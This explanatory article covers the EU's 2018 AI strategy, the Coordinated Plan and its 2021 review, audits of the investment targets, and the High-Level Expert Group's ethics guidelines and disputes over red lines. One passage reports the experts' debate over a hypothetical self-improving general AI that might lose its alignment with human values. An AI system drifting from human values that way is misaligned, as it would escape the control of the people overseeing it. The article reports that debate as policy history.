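# The EU's 2018 Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Coordinated Plan

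## What did the EU adopt in 2018, and what did it revise in 2021?

On 25 April 2018, the European Commission published the European Union's first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI), a policy document of about twenty pages titled "Artificial Intelligence for Europe". The Commission is the EU's executive body, which proposes EU laws, manages the EU budget and runs the EU's research funding programmes. On 7 December 2018, it published a Coordinated Plan of joint actions for itself and the then 28 member states, including the United Kingdom. On 21 April 2021, it published a revised version of the plan, the 2021 review, together with its proposal for the AI Act, the binding law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024.

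The 2018 strategy is a communication, and the Coordinated Plan and the 2021 review are annexes to communications. In a communication, the Commission sets out what it intends to do and invites others to act, but governments and companies do not have to comply. In the question-and-answer sheet that accompanied the Coordinated Plan, reproduced by EUbusiness, the Commission gave a single reply, beginning with "No", to the questions of whether the plan was binding and whether new laws were on the way.

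### The division of powers

The EU chose a non-binding instrument largely because of what its treaties allow. Member states carry the main responsibility for promoting AI innovation and uptake, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU-ambitie op het gebied van artificiële intelligentie* (2024), the Dutch edition of its special report on the EU's AI plans. In industrial policy, research and digital skills, the EU may support or coordinate what governments do. It also funds research through its own programme, which in 2018 was Horizon 2020. To promote coordination, the Commission can propose guidelines and indicators, organise exchanges of good practice and monitor progress. Under this approach, called the open method of coordination, governments share goals, report on them and compare results, but have no legal duty to reach them.

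The Commission had even less power over education and employment. In the strategy, it described the member states as "responsible for labour and education policies", and in the Coordinated Plan it said that skills and education fell largely under national, and sometimes regional, authority.

Most of the public money was national too. The Commission planned to spend €1.5 billion on AI research from Horizon 2020 between 2018 and 2020. France announced roughly the same sum for 2018–2022, and Germany €3 billion for 2019–2025. The European Court of Auditors (2024), in the English summary of the same audit, found that these two countries had announced the largest public investments. In the communication that introduced the plan, *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the Commission estimated that public bodies would have to invest €7 billion a year for the EU to reach its overall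 target of €20 billion in public and private investment. It proposed at least €1 billion a year from the EU's own programmes after 2020, so up to €6 billion a year would have to come from national budgets, which the Commission could not direct towards AI.

The EU has much more power when it makes rules for the single market, because it can replace diverging national rules with common, binding ones. In 2018 the Commission only examined whether existing law was adequate, but the EU later used this power to adopt the AI Act.

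### The run-up to April 2018

AI moved up the EU's agenda during 2017. In May the Commission reviewed its Digital Single Market strategy, a programme of common rules for data and online business, and stressed that Europe should be among the leaders in AI. Estonia, which held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, hosted a digital summit in Tallinn in September. In October the European Council, made up of the heads of state and government, called for a sense of urgency and invited the Commission to put forward "a European approach to artificial intelligence", on condition that it ensured a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards. The request thus included both strands of later policy, investment and rules. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2017) listed the deadline as early 2018, which the Commission roughly met.

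Europe's lag in AI investment was a major reason for the urgency. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that private investment in AI in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The ranges are wide and cover continents rather than the EU, China and the United States, but the lowest estimate for North America is still nearly four times the highest for Europe. The Commission also noted that the US government had put around €970 million into unclassified AI research in 2016, and that China was aiming for global leadership by 2030.

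The Commission was concerned about companies' uptake of the technology rather than the quality of European science. It counted 32 European institutions among the 100 most cited in AI research, compared with 30 American and 15 Chinese ones, and credited Europe with more than a quarter of the world's production of industrial and professional service robots. But in 2017 only 25 per cent of large EU companies and 10 per cent of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics. This concern helps explain why so many of the later measures were for small firms.

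On 10 April 2018, two weeks before the strategy appeared, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration of cooperation on AI at Digital Day, an event in Brussels. According to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they agreed to work together on the most important issues that AI raises, starting with Europe's competitiveness in research and deployment. The news report *Twenty-four EU countries sign artificial intelligence pact* (2018) noted that ministers would consider putting public research money into AI but promised no specific amount. Cyprus, Romania, Croatia and Greece did not sign that day; a Commission official explained that they were not opposed but might still need formal approval at home. By December every member state had signed, so later Commission documents describe the declaration as unanimous. In *Harnessing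 Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018), a commentary published by the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, the legal scholar Christian Djeffal called the declaration an "informal agreement" but thought its long-term impact might exceed that of the Facebook scandal, over which Mark Zuckerberg was testifying before the US Senate on the same day.

### The 2018 strategy

The Commission defined AI as systems that behave intelligently by analysing their surroundings and acting, with some degree of autonomy, to achieve specific goals. These systems may be purely software, such as voice assistants and search engines, or built into devices, such as drones and autonomous cars. The definition is broad enough to cover an email spam filter, and it does not explain "intelligent". This mattered little in a document about funding and coordination, because no legal obligation depended on whether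 a product counted as AI.

The strategy aims to strengthen industrial capacity and spread the use of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework.

The European Commission developed the industrial measures most fully and gave them most of the new money. It raised AI spending under Horizon 2020 by around 70 per cent and promised an "AI-on-demand platform", a single point of access to algorithms, data, computing power and expert advice. Digital Innovation Hubs, regional advice centres that already numbered more than 400, would help firms access the platform. The Commission gave the example of a small maker of metal car parts that wants to improve its production. Specialists from the hub would visit the factory, analyse the process, consult other hubs, then propose and install an AI solution, with the EU paying part of the cost. The Commission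 also planned test facilities in fields such as healthcare, transport and farming. To increase the supply of data, it proposed making more public-sector information available for reuse.

The Commission made more modest promises on jobs and skills, where the EU has little authority. It undertook to set up retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, with support from the European Social Fund, and to fund traineeships in advanced digital skills for students and recent graduates. Much of the rest consisted of studies, pilots and invitations to employers and trade unions to discuss the subject. The Commission stated explicitly that national schemes would have to provide most of the training.

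The Commission started its ethical and legal framework from law that already existed or was about to apply, above all the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect a month later. It promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 and gave the task to an independent expert group. By mid-2019, it also planned to issue guidance on the Product Liability Directive and report on gaps in the rules on safety and liability. The directive requires producers to compensate consumers for damage from defective products, whether or not the producers were negligent. The Commission treated self-regulation as a first set of benchmarks and reserved the right to review legislation "if necessary", but it did not announce a dedicated AI law.

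### The Coordinated Plan

The Coordinated Plan was meant to settle what governments would do, which the strategy had left open. Officials from the member states, Norway and Switzerland worked on it with the Commission between June and November 2018, in an existing group on the digitisation of industry. The European Commission's press release, *Member States and Commission to work together to boost artificial intelligence* (2018), presents the plan under four headings: investment, data, talent and trust. The full text, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), has more sections, including ones on the public sector and international cooperation. The table gives examples from the four areas.

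| Area | What the Commission undertook | What it encouraged member states to do |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Prepare a research partnership with industry; seek an initial €100 million for AI and blockchain companies in 2020 | Adopt a national AI strategy by mid-2019; consider vouchers, small grants and loans for smaller firms |
| Data | Open a support centre for data sharing; support a common database of anonymised cancer images that patients donate | Identify public datasets for wider reuse; match the EU's funding for health data |
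| Talent | Include joint PhD programmes in its 2020 funding call for AI research centres | Exchange practices on retaining specialists; map courses and skills needs by the end of 2020 |
| Trust | Report on gaps in safety and liability rules by mid-2019 | Create "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can test products under relaxed rules, by the end of 2020 |

The European Court of Auditors counted 60 measures in the plan, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states, and found those for the Commission more detailed. The Commission usually wrote that it "will" or "plans to" carry out its own tasks, but it mostly "encouraged" or "invited" governments to act. For example, in the plan it encouraged member states to adopt a national AI strategy or add AI to another strategy, and left the form, content and governance to each government. According to the press release, however, all member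 states "should" have a strategy by mid-2019, with investment levels and implementation measures. France, Finland, Sweden, Germany and the United Kingdom already had a dedicated strategy.

Much of the money was conditional, because the EU had not yet adopted its budget for 2021–2027 and a footnote made all EU contributions from 2020 onwards subject to later decisions. The plan was therefore firmest on 2019 and 2020, the last two years of the existing budget. For the years after 2020, the European Commission envisaged, for example, €1.5 billion for large test facilities and hoped that member states would double the sum.

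National ministers in the Council of the EU adopted conclusions welcoming the plan in February 2019, but this political support did not change its legal status. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission (2024) still described the plan as "a strategic framework for national AI strategies". That description is fair, because the plan gave governments a common list of topics and left the decisions to them.

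### The 2021 review

The Commission and the member states had intended to update the plan every year, but the first revision came after more than two years, as an annex to the European Commission's *Fostering a European approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By then most governments had written a strategy, and the Commission wanted to see them carried out. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) describes this change as a move "from intention to action" and summarizes the Commission's message as "accelerate, act and align": speed up investment, implement existing strategies in full and on time, and remove overlaps and gaps between national and EU policy.

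The review groups its proposals under four objectives:

- create the conditions for AI to develop and spread, chiefly through coordination, data and computing capacity;
- support excellence "from the lab to the market";
- ensure that AI works for people, through skills, rules that build trust and international engagement;
- build strategic leadership in high-impact sectors.

The seven sectors are climate and environment, health, robotics, the public sector, law enforcement together with migration and asylum, mobility, and agriculture. The auditors also count seven, although a footnote in the review mentions six. The Commission's count of 14 areas for joint action is also hard to reconcile with the 17 chapters that follow. The separate sectoral part was new, but some of its content was not. The 2018 plan already contained projects on medical images, connected driving and public services, and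 the Commission presented its work on health and the environment as strengthening earlier actions, partly in response to the COVID-19 pandemic and the European Green Deal, the EU's climate programme. Military AI remained outside the plan, as in 2018.

The 2021 text partly bears out the promised shift to implementation. Its chapters typically begin with what the EU has done since 2018, then give an outlook with separate tasks for the Commission and for governments, and an appendix gives a timeline of key actions. New money was also available from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund of €672.5 billion in loans and grants. The Commission expected up to €134 billion of it to go to digital measures, though AI had no reserved share.

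Other passages are much less definite. In the chapter on national strategies, the European Commission "strongly encouraged" governments to make the best use of EU funds and to update their strategies "as necessary", and its own first task was to "continue to" facilitate links between national and joint actions. It put off deciding the timeline and method for the next review until 2022, and the auditors found that it had still not settled them by the time of their audit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income economies, reviewed progress with the Commission in *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. It reported that national authorities valued the plan's overall goals but wanted more practical guidance on how to reach them.

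The legal basis for cooperation had not changed either, and some politicians considered this the real weakness. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, judged the revised plan "hardly enough" and called for a comprehensive EU roadmap. Voss (2022), in *Position Paper on the 2021 'Coordinated Plan on AI'*, accepted that the EU lacked the legislative power for everything on the list. He therefore proposed a parallel political process, modelled on the Lisbon agenda, the EU's growth programme of 2000, to put pressure on the states that lagged furthest behind. But the Lisbon agenda had relied on the open method of coordination, so a similar process would have increased political pressure on governments without legally requiring them to invest.

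## Were the investment targets met, and did national governments follow the plan?

By the Commission's estimates, the EU invested well over €20 billion in AI between 2018 and 2020 and so met its first target. But the Commission had derived that target from research and development (R&D) spending, and its estimates cover much more than R&D. R&D spending alone fell short of €20 billion. Most governments wrote the AI strategy that the plan had asked for, often late, but they never agreed on how much each would invest.

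### How the Commission arrived at €20 billion

In the 2018 strategy, the European Commission estimated that public bodies and companies in the EU had spent €4–5 billion on AI R&D in 2017. It assumed that AI received about 13 per cent of total R&D spending on information and communication technologies (ICT), because that had been AI's share of the Commission's own ICT research budget since 2014. Companies accounted for around €4 billion of the estimate. But companies may not divide their research budgets as the Commission does, and with a share of 10 per cent the baseline would have been about €1 billion lower.

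The Commission then built up the target as follows:

1. It would spend its €1.5 billion from Horizon 2020 over 2018–2020, or €500 million a year.
2. Its existing partnerships with industry, for example in robotics and big data, would add €2.5 billion over the same three years.
3. If governments and other companies made "similar investment efforts", total investment would rise to around €7 billion a year.
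4. Three years at €7 billion make €21 billion, hence "more than EUR 20 billion by the end of 2020".

The strategy does not explain how the Commission got to €7 billion. If total investment rose by 70 per cent, like the Commission's own, the baseline of €4–5 billion would become €6.8–8.5 billion, so the figure probably comes from the lower end of the baseline. The Commission and its industrial partners would supply €4 billion, a fifth of the €20 billion target, and the rest depended on governments and other companies. The target was still fairly modest, since the EU would have reached €12–15 billion if spending had stayed at its 2017 level.

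This target is cumulative, but it is easy to misread as yearly because the Commission gives a yearly baseline and then says the EU should increase "this investment" to €20 billion by the end of 2020.

The target for the years after 2020 is a yearly amount, but its meaning has shifted. In 2018 the Commission wrote that the EU should aim for more than €20 billion per year "over the following decade". Taken literally, that means more than €200 billion in ten years, and almost three times as much investment in 2021 as in 2020. By 2021 the Commission described the target as reaching €20 billion a year in the course of the decade. The OECD words it as at least €20 billion a year by 2030. Under the later wording, the EU could invest €10 billion a year until 2029 and still meet the target by reaching €20 billion in 2030.

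### Measured investment, 2018–2020

The European Court of Auditors published its audit of the EU's AI plans in May 2024. The auditors reviewed the Commission's documents and project data and interviewed its staff. They surveyed the 27 national authorities that coordinate AI policy, 20 of which replied, and interviewed the authorities in Belgium, Finland and Spain. They also examined ten completed Horizon 2020 projects on the environment, mobility and industrial robotics, and visited participants in four of them. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole programme, so the findings on spending and coordination are more reliable than those on projects.

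For total investment, the auditors relied on estimates from *AI Watch* (Evas, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022), a report by the Commission's digital policy department and its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre. The table gives these estimates in billions of euros. The comparison with the United States uses the report's high scenario and leaves out the pay of AI specialists and university teachers, for which the report had no comparable US data.

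| Year | EU, all categories (low–high scenario) | EU, categories comparable with the US | US | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7.4–8.2 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| 2019 | 10.6–12.5 | 7.8 | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| 2020 | 12.7–16.0 | 10.7 | 21.2 | 10.5 |

EU investment over the three years totalled roughly €31–37 billion, far above the target. The European Court of Auditors contrasted this with the investment gap between the EU and the United States, which more than doubled. On its English news page, it called the targets "too vague and outdated" and contrasted their lack of ambition with the aim of a globally competitive AI sector. Investment more than doubled on both sides, so the gap in euros grew even though the EU roughly kept pace. The United States invested 1.9 times as much as the EU in 2018 and 2.0 times as much in 2020.

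It is harder to say whether the EU met the Commission's 2018 target, because these estimates and the 2017 baseline measure different things. Evas and colleagues include what organisations spend on adopting AI as well as on developing it. In 2020, skills made up 34 per cent of their total, R&D 30 per cent, data and equipment 29 per cent, and intangible assets such as brands and design 7 per cent. For each category, they multiplied spending across the whole economy by an estimate of AI's share. In the high scenario, they set the share for computers, software and telecommunications equipment at 1.31 per cent, the proportion of ICT patents worldwide that are AI patents. Every €100 a company spends on software then adds €1.31 to the estimate of AI investment, whether or not the software contains any AI.

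The economy-wide data also have distortions. Ireland ranks third in the EU for 2020, with slightly over €2 billion, after its investment grew by 208 per cent in 2019. Evas and colleagues link the Irish figures to multinationals that moved sales proceeds or assets to their Irish subsidiaries. The estimates also changed between editions. Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021), in *AI Watch*, had put EU investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion, about a quarter below the later range for the same year. Even on these older figures, the EU would have passed €20 billion if investment in 2020 had matched that of 2019.

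The result changes when only R&D is compared. In the high scenario of Evas and colleagues, AI R&D in the EU was about €3.9 billion in 2019 and €4.8 billion in 2020. If 2018 was no higher than 2019, the three years total less than €13 billion. These figures exclude the United Kingdom, which belonged to the EU when the Commission estimated the baseline, but its AI R&D was only about €0.5 billion in 2020 and would not make up the difference.

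The EU probably missed the target on a strict reading of the 2018 strategy, but easily met it on a broad reading. The Commission and Evas and colleagues estimated AI's share of R&D in different ways, so their figures do not show that R&D stagnated after 2017. The Commission could have prevented this confusion by specifying how to measure the targets, but the auditors found that it had not done so, and that it had not documented any assessment that justified them.

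### The EU's own spending

The Commission came very close to meeting the part of the target it controlled directly, its own €1.5 billion. The auditors counted €1.4 billion in signed grants for 2018–2020, including €0.2 billion for recipients outside the EU. The €2.5 billion from industry is harder to check. The robotics and big data partnerships, which began in 2014 and 2015, reported €4.8 billion of private investment over their lifetimes, against a goal of €4.1 billion. The reported figure comes from an anonymised survey of member organisations, and the auditors could not establish whether it was reliable.

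The Commission and the auditors disagree on whether the EU met its investment target for 2021 and 2022. The Commission had promised €1 billion a year from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme. The auditors found €1.4 billion in signed grants, €0.6 billion less than planned. They attributed the shortfall mainly to the late start of Horizon Europe, which the EU adopted only in April 2021. In its reply, the Commission put the total for the same two years at more than €3 billion.

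Much of the difference arises because the Commission counted the money on offer in its calls for proposals, whereas the auditors counted the grants it had signed, which come months later. They also identified AI projects differently. The auditors searched project titles for terms such as "machine learning", while the Commission used labels that record the use of AI in every part of Horizon Europe. A title search probably misses relevant projects. For 2014–2017 it finds only €0.4 billion, although the Commission had reported around €1.1 billion, including work on big data and space. The Commission's labels, however, may include projects in which AI is a minor tool. Signed grants are better evidence of what researchers could use by the end of 2022, but the late start delayed much of the money rather than cancelling it.

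Facilities for companies were even slower to arrive. By mid-2023, the Commission had committed €110.8 million to four large test facilities, out of the €1.5 billion envisaged for facilities of this kind. It had opened calls for only 30 per cent of the Digital Europe Programme's AI budget. The Commission replied that such facilities take time to build and that its innovation hubs and test sites were fully operational by March 2024.

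The auditors also criticised the EU's support for young companies. They examined 20 investments from a pilot scheme for AI and blockchain firms and found that 60 per cent of the recipients had not demonstrated any breakthrough in AI and about half were outside the EU. The European Innovation Council, which funds high-risk technology companies, had paid out only €43.8 million in equity to AI firms by the end of 2022. The Commission countered that the Council had committed over €440 million to such companies in 2021–2023. That sum includes grants and proposed investments as well as equity, so it does not contradict the auditors' figure.

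The Commission also knew little about what its research grants had produced. Completed AI projects under Horizon 2020 led to 0.65 patent applications per €10 million, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole. In the ten sampled projects, the Commission monitored plans for using the results while the work was under way but did not check afterwards whether anyone carried them out. One project on cybersecurity for autonomous cars expanded its plan from 8 pages to 117 but did not lead to a commercial product. The Commission accepted the recommendation to follow up on results and said it would question grant recipients one to four years after their projects end.

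### Coordination with governments

The auditors found that the Commission had put the tools of the open method of coordination in place only in part.

Governments were slow to write their strategies. Ten member states had published one by the mid-2019 deadline, but five of those strategies were older than the plan, so the plan can have prompted at most five by then. In mid-2023 Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none. The Commission regards the 23 existing strategies as proof that the plan succeeded, "even if for some Member States with delay". The auditors agree that the plans helped prompt national strategies. But only nine of the 20 authorities that answered the survey had set multi-year targets for public spending on AI.

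A more serious weakness was that the Commission and the governments never divided the €20 billion among the member states, so nobody could tell which countries were doing too little. The auditors pointed out that the EU has a framework linking its climate targets to national contributions, and that the open method of coordination does not rule out something similar for AI. They recommended that the Commission agree on national investment targets with the governments. The Commission refused, arguing that such targets would fragment efforts and lead countries to duplicate each other's work in popular areas such as generative AI. It preferred common EU targets and pooled resources, such as the European network of supercomputers.

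The Commission has a point about computing power, because sharing it is cheaper than building it separately in each of the 27 member states. But its argument is weaker against national targets themselves. A government could meet a spending target by paying into joint projects, and an agreed total would not have to specify which areas of research the money supports.

The planned annual reviews never took place. The Commission wrote one internal progress report, in 2022, which covered some of its own actions and none of the recommendations to governments. Of 38 actions due in 2021 or 2022, 20 were late. The Joint Research Centre compared national strategies in three reports between 2020 and 2022, but the Commission did not turn them into recommendations and then stopped the comparisons. The group of national officials had no written terms of reference. Research received most of the public money,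 but the group did not discuss the research agenda apart from some infrastructure projects. In the United States, by contrast, a standing committee coordinated the AI research of federal agencies from 2018.

The Commission answered that it had set up a new expert group with the member states in 2022 and begun developing a new monitoring system with the OECD in 2023. The OECD surveyed all 27 governments in 2024 and interviewed 23 of them. By December 2024, 24 countries had a national strategy and the other three were preparing one, but only 12 had a dedicated budget for their strategy. The rest paid for AI through individual ministries or general digitalisation programmes.

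Most governments told the OECD that they had considered the EU plan when writing their own, and their priority sectors broadly match it. But the OECD concluded that domestic agendas largely determine the content of national AI policy, and it found little organised cooperation across borders. The exceptions include cloud computing, supercomputers and genomic data, where countries share infrastructure.

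### What became of the targets

In reply to the audit, the Commission acknowledged that the 2018 target could no longer serve as a benchmark because the rise of generative AI had pushed investment beyond all projections, and it agreed to develop a new one. It rejected four of the eight parts of the auditors' recommendations, including those to label AI spending across the whole EU budget and to set AI-specific performance targets, both of which it considered too burdensome. Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) described the number of rejections as unusually high.

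National ministers largely took the Commission's side. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), economic and finance ministers agreed on 5 November that the 2018 targets were no longer a useful benchmark. They called for "well-founded, future-proof investment targets" and a revision of the 2021 plan. They also warned that prescriptive national targets could distort investment, a position that also spared their own budgets. They were more open than the Commission to measurable performance targets, as long as these did not burden grant recipients.

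A better measure of investment has been hard to find. *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau and colleagues, 2025) used the same four broad categories as Evas and colleagues, again with estimated AI shares. According to the OECD's summary of the study, *Measuring AI investment*, the EU invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, 73 per cent of it from private companies. That is about 16 times the highest estimate for 2020 and almost 13 times the yearly target.

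AI investment accelerated after 2019, but the jump is too large to be explained by growth alone. The two studies calculate AI's share differently, and the OECD describes its own method as experimental. Science|Business reported only €8 billion of venture capital for AI in the EU in the same year, against €55 billion in the United States. Because estimates for a single year differ by a factor of 30 depending on what they include, the €20 billion target means little.

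The European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report*, a notice about the OECD's findings, still gives the plan's investment target as at least €20 billion a year by 2030. It presents two newer documents, the AI Continent Action Plan and the Apply AI Strategy, as ways to strengthen cooperation under the plan, not as replacements for it.

In January 2024 the Commission announced a package of around €4 billion in public and private money for generative AI by 2027, including €2.1 billion for "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with services for developers. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 draws on InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion, of which €20 billion is for computing sites much larger than the AI factories. That €20 billion is as much as the Commission once hoped the whole EU would invest in three years. Like the original target, the €200 billion is money the Commission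 hopes to raise, largely from others.

The Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 focuses on AI use in industry and the public sector. The EU has a separate goal for 75 per cent of companies to use digital technologies such as cloud computing, data analytics and AI by 2030. The auditors treated this as a target for AI itself and compared it with the 8 per cent of companies that used AI in 2021. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put that share at 20 per cent in 2025.

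## What did the High-Level Expert Group write, and what was disputed?

In June 2018 the Commission appointed independent advisers to the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group wrote voluntary Ethics Guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI (April 2019) and policy recommendations for governments and EU institutions (June 2019). All its members signed the guidelines, but they disagreed about which uses of AI Europe should rule out, and some publicly criticised the texts they had helped to write.

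### The members and their working method

The Commission published its call for experts on 9 March 2018, several weeks before the strategy. It chose 52 people from 28 countries, 44 per cent of them women. According to the affiliations on the published list, nearly half worked for companies or business associations, including Google, SAP, Bosch and Zalando. About a third came from universities and research institutes, and seven from consumer, digital-rights, disability, labour and similar organisations. A few worked for public bodies. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, chaired the group.

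Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives a detailed inside account. Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group at the Commission and largely defends its work. She explains that the Commission included companies because the guidelines would depend on companies applying them voluntarily. The group worked by consensus and would vote only if consensus failed. Any member could withhold their signature and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did so for the Ethics Guidelines. However, a note on the first page of the guidelines stated that members did not necessarily agree with every sentence.

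The Commission also set up the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. The expert group acted as its steering group. Members could discuss drafts with the experts but had no say in adopting them. The Alliance had over 2,700 members when the Commission welcomed the guidelines in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

### From the draft to the Ethics Guidelines

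The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had nine months to write the guidelines, a deadline that some of its members criticised. It published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December and invited comments for six weeks. It received more than 500, and officials from the member states gave their views in January. The final text appeared on 8 April 2019.

In the draft, trustworthy AI had two components: an "ethical purpose", which included compliance with the law, and technical robustness. Many commenters objected that the group was mixing up law and ethics, as if a company could choose whether to respect fundamental rights. A small legal task force went through the text to remove the confusion, and the final version has three components. AI should be:

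- lawful, complying with all applicable laws;
- ethical, respecting principles and values that may go beyond the law;
- robust, both technically and in its social setting, because a well-meant system can still cause harm.

The group derived its ethical principles from fundamental rights. It started with five principles from AI4People, a project whose authors included several members of the group. The final text kept four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people can understand how a system works and hold someone responsible for it. The group dropped the fifth principle, beneficence, or "do good", which according to Smuha was one of the points members disagreed on most.

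The final version also reduced the draft's ten practical requirements to seven, mostly by merging related items, such as safety with robustness and privacy with data governance. A new heading, societal and environmental well-being, kept part of the draft's material on doing good.

The group also replaced the aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe" with a framework for all AI used in Europe, wherever its developers are based. It added a section on conflicts between principles, under which developers who cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off should not proceed with the system in that form.

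### The seven requirements and the assessment list

The table summarises the requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The last column applies each one to a tool trained on an employer's past hiring decisions to rank job applications.

| Requirement | Meaning | What the developer of the hiring tool should do |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and supervise the system | Let recruiters override the ranking, and guard against their relying on it too heavily |
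| Technical robustness and safety | The system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan | Test it on unusual CVs, and plan for what happens when it fails |
| Privacy and data governance | The data are protected, of good quality and open only to those with a legitimate need | Assess the privacy risks, and remove personal details that the tool does not need |
| Transparency | People can trace and understand decisions, and know that they are dealing with AI | Record how the tool reaches a ranking, and explain its limits to recruiters and applicants |
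| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to all | Compare results for different groups, and check that disabled applicants can use it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | The system benefits society, including future generations, and limits environmental damage | Consider its effects on recruiters' work and its energy use |
| Accountability | Someone is responsible for the outcomes, and people can obtain redress | Allow audits, and give rejected applicants a way to complain |

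The assessment list turns these requirements into questions for the developer. On fairness, for example, the developer of the hiring tool would have to consider whether the past decisions represent the people who will apply, which definition of fairness to use and how to test for bias. If the tool shortlisted 30 per cent of male applicants and 15 per cent of female ones, the developer should investigate the difference, but the list has no threshold above which a difference is unacceptable.

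Members were reluctant to publish the list untested. They had planned to try it on several use cases first but ran out of time. At the group's suggestion, the Commission ran a pilot from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with an online survey, in-depth interviews and feedback through the AI Alliance. Over 350 stakeholders took part, according to *AI HLEG*, the European Commission's notice on the final version. The group presented that version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. The final list keeps the seven headings.

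Some philosophers object to the format of the guidelines. *When There's no Fun in Funding*, their guest post on ethics washing for Daily Nous, criticises the guidelines, among other initiatives, for treating ethics as a matter of checklists and design choices instead of continuing critical reflection. The group had anticipated this objection, warning in its draft that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and that no code could replace ethical reasoning. The warning shows that the group did not intend the guidelines to be used this way, but a company short of time could still treat them as a checklist.

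### Long-term risks from advanced AI

No subject divided the members longer than the risks of AI far more capable than the systems of the time. In the draft, the group named three possible long-term concerns:

- artificial consciousness, meaning systems with subjective experience, which might suffer and might need rights of their own;
- artificial moral agents, which would reach moral judgements and act on them without human direction;
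- artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision and might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had implemented those values carefully.

The group argued for including them because the damage might be very high, even if the probability seemed very low at the time. It therefore made sense, the group wrote, to spend resources on reducing the uncertainty. The group also said that its members had not agreed on the passage and asked for comments from the public, which was just as divided.

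Smuha reports that the members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting before adopting the guidelines. Most accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment, but they disagreed on whether these particular developments were real risks. In the final text, the group kept a short passage on long-term concerns and called for regular assessments. It moved the examples to a footnote and said there that many people considered them unrealistic. The group did include people who took such risks seriously. According to *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, the centre's co-founder Jaan Tallinn was a member and two of its researchers gave advice.

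### The policy and investment recommendations

On 26 June 2019 the group published 33 recommendations to the EU and its member states. Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* describes them as calls for action by policymakers, whereas the guidelines were for organisations that build or use AI. Many are about investment and uptake, including research funding, skills and help for companies. Others are about regulation, which the group had deliberately left out of the guidelines.

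The group proposed that regulation should depend on risk. Policymakers would first identify the EU laws that already applied to AI and look for gaps, then consider binding duties for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Smuha lists traceability, auditability and oversight before a system enters use as possible duties. Under this approach, the developer of a hiring tool might have to keep records and allow inspections, while the developer of a music recommender might have no new duties.

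The group also called for a ban on AI-enabled mass scoring of individuals, an end to disproportionate and mass surveillance, and action against commercial surveillance, according to *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by ALLAI, an organisation that three of the group's members founded. The group also proposed to "define red lines" in dialogue with stakeholders, which left most decisions about which uses of AI to rule out to a later process.

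The digital-rights organisation Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, welcomed the call to ban mass scoring. But it said in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) pointed out that many of the recommendations only called for further study and that the proposed limits on emotion tracking were vague.

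### "Ethics washing" and the red lines

The best-known criticism came from Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group. In his April 2019 opinion piece *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a case of "ethical white-washing". He explained in Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) that ethics washing is when companies cultivate ethical debates to delay or prevent binding law.

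Metzinger's main evidence was what happened to the "red lines", a list of things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. He and a colleague from Zalando were responsible for drafting the list, which included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and AI that people can no longer understand or control. By his account, the chair first asked him to delete the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives and members who wanted a more positive vision then insisted on removing the term "red lines". The group dropped three of the items, weakened the rest and called them "critical concerns".

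The published texts support part of this account. The heading "critical concerns" already appears in the December draft, so the wording changed before the public consultation. In the draft's chapter on rights, the group wrote that governments should "never" subject citizens to systematic scoring. A few pages later, it wrote only that such scoring endangers freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate. The documents don't show who pressed for the weaker wording, but other members described the negotiations in interviews for AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, whose full title blames industry for defusing the guidelines.

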